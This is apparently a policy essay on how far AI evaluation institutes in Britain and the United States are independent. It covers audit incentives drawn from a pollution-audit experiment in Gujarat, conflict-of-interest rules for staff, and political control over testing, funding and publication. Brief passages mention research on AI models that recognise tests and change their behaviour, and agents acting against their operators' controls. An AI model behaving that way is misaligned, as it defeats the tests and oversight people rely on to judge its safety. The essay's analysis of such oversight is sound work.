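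The old system had several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, firms could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

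Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
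- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

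Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, to find out how honest the ordinary reports were. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing better auditors.

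Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. This pattern makes sense because the regulator punished the worst offenders most severely. In the year before the study, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants.

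The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, since the researchers introduced most of them together. When auditors under the new system began earning bonuses for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported rose sharply. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not assigned them at random. Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015 and required random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

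### What an institute could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. AISI and the US centre already pay their own staff from public money, so the lesson applies mainly to private auditors like those in the American bills. If developers could choose and pay their auditors, a government licence might not be enough to keep the auditors honest, since certification and limits on repeat work failed to do so in Gujarat. Developers could instead pay a fee set by law into a pool, from which a public body would pay the auditors. The fee would have to be high enough to cover a thorough test.

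Random assignment needs many qualified people. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at plants in the study. Perhaps only a handful of teams can test whether a model could attack a control system, and fewer still have security clearances. If there were three such teams, a developer could hire them all for other work and have some influence over whichever one was drawn. The European rules let the Commission match experts to tasks by skill and availability, which makes better use of scarce specialists but allows officials to favour a lenient one. An institute could draw lots among those qualified for a particular test, and could enlarge the pool by sharing evaluators with allied institutes.

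Repeat checks are promising, but their results are harder to interpret in AI than in Gujarat, where auditors and checkers measured the same pollutants with the same standard procedures. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that there is still no standard way to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. When an agent books a flight, he said, older methods would check only whether it had made the booking, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Two honest teams might therefore disagree because the second used a better method.

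Chance would also cause disagreements. If the model succeeds in 3% of its attacks on the water plant, a team making 100 attempts will see between zero and seven successes about 99% of the time. One honest team could report that the attack never worked while another saw it work six times. A bonus based on a single repeat check would often reward luck, so an institute would need to compare evaluators over many tests. It would also have to avoid rewarding agreement for its own sake, so that an evaluator who found an unusual attack the second team had missed would not earn less.

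Keeping a second evaluation secret would also be difficult. The developer would usually have to give the second team access to the same version of the model, so it might know that a check was coming. Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when their auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls that day. The Indian Express reported that AISI is studying whether models themselves recognise tests and change their behaviour. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, both teams could get the same misleading result.

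Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could punish the plants. The EU's AI Office can fine a developer, so better evaluators could have a similar effect there. AISI and the US centre have no such power. Copying the Gujarat system might make their findings more accurate without making developers fix anything.

### Evaluators whom developers hire

Developers also hire outside evaluators. In the White House accord of September 2026, leading companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, the Associated Press reported.

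The auditors' task is narrow. An auditor who checked only for unintended behaviour might have no reason to report that a model could break into a water plant. The model could have this ability while working exactly as intended, because its designers might have wanted it to be good at finding security flaws. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but a promise about a model's behaviour does not show what the model could do for an attacker.

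The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms. But the Associated Press pointed out that the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. In the water-plant case, the developer could allow a firm two days of testing when it needed two weeks. It could also accept the unwelcome result and hire a different firm for the next model. The first firm would know that this could happen before it started work, and so would its competitors.

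This resembles the old system in Gujarat, but AI companies have stronger reasons to want honest tests than the polluting plants did. A company whose model helped cut off a city's water would face lawsuits and lose customers, so it may want an outside evaluator to find the fault before release. Hired evaluators can also work with models and documents that a government tester may not see. Their findings are useful to a company that wants to repair its model, but less so to outsiders, who cannot easily tell whether the company chose the evaluator for skill or leniency.

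Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that the growth of company evaluations left the role of government testers unclear. An institute could do what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat and repeat a random sample of the hired evaluators' tests. Developers would then have less to gain from choosing a lenient firm. But the institute would need access to the same models, which a developer could refuse under a voluntary agreement.

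#### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but belongs to an outside organisation. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Such an evaluator could notice the water-plant problem while the company was still training the model, months before an institute received it for a three-week test. She could also ask engineers why a result had changed, which is hard to do from outside.

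She would depend every day on the cooperation of the company, which could keep her out of a meeting, restrict her computer access or end the placement. She might also come to see problems as her new colleagues do. Duflo and colleagues cited earlier research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but in their own study the same audit firms became more honest when the incentives changed.

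A public body could therefore choose embedded evaluators, pay them from a common fund and move them to another company after a fixed period. American bank regulators already station examiners at the largest banks, which cannot remove them over embarrassing findings. An evaluator whose access depends only on an AI company's promise lacks this protection. A law could require the company to keep the evaluator until her placement ended, unless the public body agreed to remove her, and allow her to report the water-plant result directly to the institute.

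## Conflicts of interest and staff who come from AI companies

Many people who know how to test advanced AI models learned to do so at the companies that build them. An institute that hires them gains their skill, but it has to consider any shares they own and the jobs they may later want.

An official has a conflict of interest when a financial or personal stake could bias her judgement on a matter she handles, or could reasonably appear to. If the evaluator in the water-plant case owns shares in the developer, she has a conflict because her report could delay the launch and lower their value. This is true even if she would never let the shares influence her. Her husband's shares would create the same problem.

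A conflict of interest requires a stake in the result, though people often confuse it with past employment, shared beliefs or political loyalty. An evaluator who left the developer three years ago and sold her shares no longer gains or loses from the result, though she may still think well of her old team. One who believes that AI could destroy humanity may search harder for dangerous abilities, and one who admires the minister may want to spare him trouble. All of these can affect judgement, but remedies for financial stakes, such as selling shares, do not fit them well. A belief leads to a conflict only when a stake comes with it, such as a grant from a funder who shares the belief.

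### The tools and the American rules

Disclosure shows the institute, and sometimes the public, what an official owns. It doesn't remove the official's financial stake, but nobody can apply the other remedies without it. Selling the shares removes the stake, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, disrupts work little if a colleague can take over, but a great deal if the official is the team's only expert on control systems. Waiting periods temporarily bar a new official from matters involving her former employer, or restrict what a former official may do for a new employer.

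In the United States, criminal law requires some recusals. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids federal employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The ban also applies when the interest belongs to the employee's spouse, minor child or business partner, or to an organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job.

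The official who appointed the employee can waive the ban in advance by deciding in writing that the interest is too small to affect her work. An expert on an advisory committee can get a waiver on the looser ground that the government's need for her outweighs the possible conflict. The public can ask to see both kinds of waiver, though agencies may withhold parts of them. Section 209 generally bars anyone outside government from supplementing a federal salary, so a developer could not make up the pay a former researcher lost by joining the US centre.

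Ethics regulations have separate rules for former employers. Under the version in the Federal Register (2024), an employee must generally stay out of matters involving a former employer for one year after resigning, if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. The period is two years if the employer gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that she might join the government. USDA's *Subpart E* gives the example of an official who left a company two months before it competed for a government contract. He is not allowed to recommend the winner, even though he has cut all ties with the company.

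An agency can make an exception when it needs the employee's help badly enough. It may consider how hard it would be to give the work to someone else, but not the employee's reputation for honesty. The rule covers only matters with specific parties, so general rule-making falls outside it, as CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* explains. A researcher who had just left OpenAI and sold her shares might have to avoid tests of its models for a year, yet in her first week she could help write a testing standard for the whole industry, which could matter more to OpenAI than any single test.

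Under the regulations, an employee begins "seeking employment" as soon as she responds to an approach about a job with anything but a refusal. In one of the regulations' examples, an auditor working at a military contractor's offices hears that the company may be hiring, and she begins seeking employment when she asks what the work would involve. If the water-plant evaluator asked the developer's recruiter the same question, she would have to stop testing the developer's model.

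Section 207 of the same title restricts how former officials may represent others before the government. They may never do so on a specific matter they handled personally and substantially, and senior officials generally may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. The section does not bar former officials from working for a developer.

### The British rules

Britain relies less on criminal law. The Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to use their position to further private interests, and a breach is usually a disciplinary matter. People whom ministers appoint directly, such as Hogarth, follow a code for board members of public bodies. They must declare their own interests and those of close family, and the department then agrees conditions with each of them.

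Under the Business Appointment Rules, senior civil servants generally need approval for new outside jobs for two years after leaving public service. The approval can come with a delay or limits on lobbying. The rules are not law, so the government has few ways to punish someone who ignores them.

Similar rules apply to former ministers, including Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI and sought approval in 2025 to become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official reviewers noted in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had not seen government information for 14 months and that his role would not include advising on specific British policies. They also accepted that it would be hard to show that everything he had known was out of date. AI may be unusual because technical secrets age quickly, while knowledge of how ministers and officials think can stay useful for years.

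### Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had invested in several AI companies before ministers made him chair of the British taskforce in June 2023. Four of these companies were directly relevant to the taskforce's work: Anthropic; Stability AI, which makes image generators; Conjecture, an AI safety company; and Lakera, which sells protection against attacks on AI models. According to DSIT, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to receive no personal gain from his holding in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI firm, although the department considered it outside the taskforce's scope.

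The sale price was based on each company's value when he became chair. If a stake was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £400,000 when he sold it, he would have received only £100,000, and the buyer would have got it for £300,000 less than it was worth. This prevented him from profiting from anything he did as chair. The register does not list the buyers, the size of the stakes or the dates of the sales.

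Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope, to recuse himself from public purchasing decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and to keep confidential what he learned as chair. The confidentiality promise is hard to check. For example, an investor who knew about the water-plant finding would realise that water companies were about to need better security, and could back a start-up selling it, which might not count as directly within an AI institute's scope. There is no evidence that Hogarth used information in this way.

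The public learned about these measures late. In September 2023 Baroness Stowell, chair of a House of Lords committee, asked the science department how it was handling his conflicts. Munby (2023), the department's permanent secretary, replied in October that she had reviewed his holdings in detail and signed a joint statement with him. She would not publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive. She added that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, which suggests that some were unfinished four months after his appointment.

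DSIT first published his declaration on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he became chair. The safeguards look strong, especially the fixed sale price. But until DSIT published the declaration, outsiders could not check what had happened to his stake in Anthropic, even though the institute depended on the company for access to its models.

The government has since shown that it can publish sooner. In August 2026 Sovereign AI, a government unit that supports British AI companies, appointed Suzanne Ashman as managing partner. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), published that month, also explained how the unit chose her from more than 60 candidates without involving ministers.

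### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford, AISI's first vice-chair, had a much longer list of investments. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists dozens of companies, including Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired. The institute's chair and vice-chair therefore shared a business interest, though not in a leading AI developer.

The department set detailed conditions in January 2025, when Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. He could make no new investments in AI and had to stay out of public purchasing decisions. He also had to try to sell his shares in Faculty for "no more than" their value when he signed. This wording is better than the description of Hogarth's sales, because a fixed price could have protected an official from losses if the shares had fallen. For ten weeks after the job ended, Clifford could not make investment decisions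 at Entrepreneur First, the venture capital firm he ran.

DSIT published the declaration when answering a freedom of information request. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role* reports that the department did not publish details of Entrepreneur First's own investments, apparently because they were commercially sensitive. Readers could therefore see that Clifford had a stake in the firm, but not which AI companies might make that stake more valuable.

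The published conditions dealt mainly with investments and did not rule out a later job with a developer. In 2026 Clifford took a post managing international affairs at Anthropic and planned to continue as chair of ARIA. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a "clear conflict of interest" because ARIA spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. According to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA the following week but agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a successor.

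The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* pointed out that nobody had accused Clifford of doing anything improper. He still had a conflict of interest, because he would have worked for Anthropic while chairing ARIA, whose decisions could affect the company. The government had reportedly been willing to let him do both. In a letter on the UK Parliament's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* page, a committee chair asked whether existing rules were strict enough to catch conflicts before the government approved an appointment.

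### Paul Christiano and the staff revolt

The dispute over Paul Christiano was mostly about his beliefs. In March 2024, before the Commerce Department announced his appointment to the US institute, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* claimed that NIST staff were threatening to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. One source also alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process, and the appointment reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

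VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources whom it described as having direct knowledge. It did not say that they worked at NIST, how many people had threatened to leave or whether anyone had told Raimondo. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (McBride, 2024) cited the story as an early sign that politics was damaging NIST's neutrality, but offered no further witnesses. A report quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* described the opposition as rumour. Some staff may well have objected, but the extent of the opposition is unknown.

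His job and career are better documented. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named him head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of advanced models. He had led an OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as people intend. The announcement did not mention whether he still had a financial interest in the company or which matters he would recuse himself from. This omission does not suggest wrongdoing, since such announcements rarely cover ethics arrangements and section 208 applied to him anyway.

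Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, so the one-year rule on former employers no longer covered OpenAI. But until he joined the institute, he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Ethics officials would have had to consider whether this should keep him away from tests of Anthropic's models for a year. The reported objections concerned his ideas, although the trusteeship was closer to what conflict rules cover.

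The ethics regulations expressly do not require employees to recuse themselves because of their "political, religious, or moral views". The staff's reported worry could have been reasonable even so, because a head of testing who expects a catastrophe might neglect more ordinary harms such as bias. But President Biden had already asked the institute, in an executive order, to study chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that work. The institute could have limited the influence of Christiano's beliefs by publishing its methods and hiring people who disagreed with him.

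### Should institutes bar former company staff?

A stricter policy would bar anyone who had worked for a leading developer. Such a ban is hard to defend unless past employers shape people's judgement, recusal and waiting periods do not correct for this, and enough able people can be found elsewhere.

There is some evidence that regulators' past employers influence their decisions. *A Test of the Revolving Door Hypothesis at the FCC* (Gormley, 1979) examined votes at the US broadcasting regulator. Commissioners who had worked in broadcasting tended to favour the industry more, although party membership predicted their votes better. A ban on former industry staff would therefore have left the larger influence in place. Sympathies also have more room to affect a policy vote than the result of a test of whether an AI model can break into a control system.

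Research on the "revolving door" between government and industry gives more reason to worry about where officials go next. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts at private credit-rating agencies inflated their ratings of companies they were about to join, but not of other companies. AI evaluators are in a similar position because they also make technical judgements about companies that might hire them.

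The prospect of a private job can also make officials tougher. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The results mostly fitted the idea that lawyers pursue cases hard to show future employers their skill, though some lawyers seemed to go easier on defendants. An evaluator could likewise impress AI companies by finding a flaw that everyone else had missed.

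A ban on hiring from developers would not address this problem, because someone who joined an institute from a university could still soften a report in the hope of a job at OpenAI. Recusal helps once job talks begin, but the patent study also found that examiners were lenient towards firms that merely might have hired them. A waiting period after public service would do more, because it makes a favour less valuable to both sides. The Gujarat audit experiment suggested that pay also matters.

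Long waiting periods could put off recruits, so an institute might have to pay people while they wait. If 20 of AISI's roughly 100 staff left each year and each received six months' pay at the £145,000 rate, the cost would be about £1.45 million. AISI could afford that from its annual budget of around $80 million. The US centre's budget is about one-eighth as large, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so it would find a similar scheme much harder to fund.

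The claim that enough able people exist elsewhere looks weakest. According to FedScoop, Kratsios wants talented people to work for the government temporarily, in "tours of duty", because it struggles to match private pay. That assumes people will move between companies and the state. AISI has benefited from such moves. *Reflections on AISI* was written by someone who left Google DeepMind to become a research director at the institute and, two years later, planned to leave for a new non-profit rather than a developer.

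Universities supply evaluators too, including most of the EU's scientific panel, but panel members work part-time and may have past ties to developers. Many academics also receive research money or computing power from AI companies. A ban on former company employees would therefore leave some industry influence in place, and it would mainly exclude the people with the most direct experience of unreleased models.

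A narrower policy would deal with most of the risk. An institute could require new staff to sell their shares in developers before they start, keep them away from a former employer's models for at least a year, and pay for a waiting period when they leave. If the water-plant team had four specialists and two had recently left the developer, the other two would run the test. This would be slow, and a smaller team might not be able to do it. In that case, the institute could let a former employee advise on how the model works while someone else decides what the results mean.

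### When a conflict rule serves the government

Recusal is harder for a director. A director from a leading developer would have to stay out of some of the institute's most important decisions for a year, and her deputy would need the authority to make them. A government could reasonably reject a candidate for that reason. Collin Burns's recent work at Anthropic may have raised this difficulty, but the Commerce Department never made that argument in public.

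The government also had a stake, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic when officials dropped Burns. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, according to Straight Arrow News. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between them. In such a dispute, officials can use a link to the company as a proxy for political disloyalty. Excluding people for that link would then impose the kind of political test that the ethics regulations are meant to prevent.

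The power to grant waivers adds to the danger, because a commerce secretary who decides which interests are too small to matter can excuse a loyal candidate who owns shares in one developer and reject a critic who once worked for another. Both decisions might look like ordinary ethics work. An independent ethics official could make them instead, under a rule that is published before the search begins and applies to every developer. When rejecting a candidate, the official would have to explain why recusal would not be enough. Without such a rule, a researcher from OpenAI could go from acceptable to unacceptable within two months only because her former employer had refused a government contract.

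## Who controls the tests, the money and the publication of results

A director can have little control over the water-plant finding even if she owns no shares in any developer, won her job in an open competition and has a secure five-year term. Someone else may tell her to test a different model. The developer may withhold its model, perhaps because a government asked it to. A legislature can cut her budget, and an official can order her to keep the report private.

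Whoever controls an institute's direction, access, money and publications can influence it without replacing its director. Much of the evidence for this comes from the United States in 2026 and relies on anonymous officials, so confirmed claims need to be distinguished from press reports.

### Who directs the tests

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its two sources, both former officials, stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The AP did not name the office or the person who made the request. The request may have been part of the October plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

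Informal arrangements are harder to challenge than formal ones because they may leave no document. A formal transfer normally produces an order, or at least a new organisation chart, that a congressional committee can ask to see. If a White House aide told the evaluators to postpone the water-plant test and look at a Chinese model first, the commerce secretary could truthfully tell Congress that he had not told them to do so.

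The AP also called the centre an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. It may have meant only that the centre is a distinct unit, which would give a director no legal ground for refusing an instruction. Independent agencies in the American government usually sit outside the cabinet departments, and Congress has often limited the president's power to remove their leaders. Neither is true of the centre. Its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks but no limits on who may change or stop a test.

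#### Tests that belong to other agencies

The White House can also reduce the centre's role by giving important tests to other agencies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to a letter by the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026), the order told the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Those agencies would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

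Some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The centre still leads unclassified evaluations, according to its official page, so it could run a sound test of the water-plant model while officials relied on a classified test its staff had not designed.

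Ten days later, a Commerce Department order cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, which showed how little the centre's results could count. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) from five Democratic senators. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later, after private negotiations.

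The centre is part of the department that issued the order, and the centre's staff seem to have tested one of the models days earlier. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre had only a peripheral role in the decision and that its evaluations seemed to have had little influence. On 3 August the five senators asked the administration which officials were responsible for evaluating models and what part the centre played. They also asked whether outside experts could take part and how a company could contest a decision.

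#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced another body with influence over AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times. It coordinates the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI, as well as its dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups.

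The AP's account does not show that the centre's staff report to the force. The force could still influence how the government uses the centre's results, because it coordinates the agencies that would act on them. Its task gives it a reason to take the water-plant finding seriously, since an attack would damage the country, but also a reason to want an American model released on time.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon official showed the administration treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, the centre might test thoroughly whether a model could be used to attack water plants but never examine whether it leaks patients' records.

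### Jade Leung's two jobs

Closeness to a head of government can also help an institute. In August 2025 Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, also became the British prime minister's adviser on AI. She split her time between Downing Street and the institute, and as adviser reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She held both jobs until the end of September 2026.

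The main argument for this arrangement is that someone who understood AISI's tests could explain them to the person with the most power to act. A warning about water plants could reach the prime minister the same day, without several officials simplifying it first. Transformer mentioned Leung's two roles when explaining why AISI appeared to have more influence across government than the American centre. AISI also had more money and worked closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so her access cannot explain the whole difference.

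The argument against Leung holding both roles starts with what the prime minister wanted from her. The government announced that she would support him in "unlocking the benefits" of AI and linked her work to economic growth. For more than a year, she helped to lead the search for dangerous AI abilities while advising on how the country could profit from the technology. If the prime minister was hoping for a developer's data centres, Leung would have known better than anyone else at AISI how unwelcome the water-plant finding would be.

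An official who briefs the prime minister could skew the findings without suppressing any, by asking evaluators to repeat an awkward test but accepting a reassuring result the first time. An attack that works 3% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a test of 33 attempts. If it must succeed in two such tests before anyone reports it, the chance that it is reported falls to about 40%. Repeating tests is good practice only if the institute does it whatever the first result.

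The double role could also have weakened AISI's director, because a member of his staff could discuss the institute's work with the prime minister without him. There is no evidence that Leung changed a finding or secretly bypassed a director. The government had also announced her role, so Parliament could ask about it, whereas the American public learned of the informal reporting arrangement from anonymous former officials.

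AISI could keep most of the benefit by having someone who does not run the tests brief the prime minister and sending him the evaluators' written findings at the same time. That adviser would probably understand the tests less well than Leung did, but could bring an evaluator to answer questions.

### Access that another government can stop

AISI tests models that American companies own, so a decision in Washington can cut off its access. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*.

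In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute added that it spoke to Anthropic and other companies every day and still had long-standing arrangements to test their models. The passage ANI quoted did not mention a White House request.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These statements are compatible with one another, but they leave important gaps:

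| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI | Two anonymous people, through Politico | Reported only |
| No organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it | AISI, repeating what Anthropic had told it | On the record, without a reason |
| AISI lost access to other new models | Press reports | Ministers never confirmed it |
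| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Narayan | On the record |
| AISI was testing the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in October | Narayan's phrase "the latest generation" might include them | Unclear |

Narayan's announcement does not make clear whether AISI's testing had stopped and then resumed. He said that officials had worked for several weeks to "retain" access, without saying that AISI had lost any. The only model he named was Google's Gemini, but the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI could have been testing Gemini while the request was still in force.

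He was more cautious when asked about the future. According to The Indian Express, he was confident AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The United States could have a reasonable case for testing first. If a new model can break into computer networks, it may want to know before more people gain access, including those in a friendly country. But even a short delay can weaken a test. Suppose AISI could make 100 attempts on the water plant in three weeks, and the American review took up the first two weeks. AISI would then have time for only about 33 attempts, and its chance of missing the problem would rise from about 5% to 37%.

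Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit their models to AISI, but this might not guarantee access. The June order to Anthropic showed that Washington can order companies to restrict foreign nationals' access, not only ask them to. A similar order could cover AISI's evaluators and leave the developer unable to obey both governments. Transformer reported that the American and British institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and tests, but this would be unlikely to stop the White House from restricting a model.

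AISI can always test open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them, but they tend to be less capable. In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If AISI could test only open-weight models, it would miss the models most likely to be able to attack a water plant.

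### Annual and multi-year money

AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint, more than eight times the US centre's $10 million. In 2026 the US centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. That gave it about $15 million for the year, Transformer reported, so AISI's budget was a little less than six times as large.

The loan made up a third of the centre's money that year. A White House budget official chairs the board that awards such loans, so this money also linked the centre to the president's staff.

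The difference in budgets may already affect what the institutes find. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their models in 2026 listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. But the centre may have reported weaknesses privately or concentrated on other tests.

How long the funding lasts matters as well as the amount. The US centre is funded one year at a time, so if it published a water-plant finding in June, the developer's allies in Congress could respond by trying to cut the centre's budget for the fiscal year that begins in October. They would not need to mention the finding, because members of Congress propose cuts every year for many reasons.

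Because the centre's budget is annual, its supporters also have to keep arguing for its funding. In an April 2026 letter (U.S. House, 2026), members of Congress argued that NIST and the centre would support American competitiveness, the AI Action Plan and "other Administration priorities". That is a sensible way to ask for money, but it gives the centre a reason to avoid work that does not fit those priorities.

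The centre also has support from OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, which called in June for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI was asking Congress to use public money, and it may sincerely want a stronger tester. But a director who needed OpenAI's support for next year's budget would have a reason to keep the company friendly.

British funding is more secure because the government plans much of its spending several years ahead. Mint reported that AISI received £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at its current budget. This lets the director reserve computing power and hire people for long projects. A minister who wanted to punish her by cutting the institute's funding would have to reopen an agreed plan, and other ministers and the press might notice.

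Multi-year funding gives AISI only limited protection, because Parliament still approves spending each year and a department can move money between its programmes. It would protect AISI better if the money had its own budget line and ministers had to explain any cut to Parliament.

In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP did not report how many years the money would cover. If AISI received it all in one year, its budget for that year would almost triple. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, an increase of about 45%. The longer period would be better for independence, provided later governments kept the promise, because AISI would not face a sudden drop after a year and have to ask for more.

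### The halt in publication

Within about a week of the June executive order, administration officials including Cairncross told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the reprinted Hindustan Times report. The officials also told the centre to remove its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but, in her quoted remarks, neither confirmed nor denied the instructions.

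Budd raised the halt on 26 June, although the AP dated Congress's questions about it to August. He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported giving the NSA a role, but argued that open findings helped other researchers and that the centre's reports on Chinese models helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

In his August letter, Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify blocking the reports and removing the announcement. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied. The AP's November story included no official explanation for the halt.

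#### What the centre still published

The centre published at least two assessments after the June instruction, so the AP's statement that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, nine days after the centre finished its work on that Chinese model. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. On 16 October the centre, the NSA and CISA published guidance on preparing for incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The draft guide on measuring uplift came out in November.

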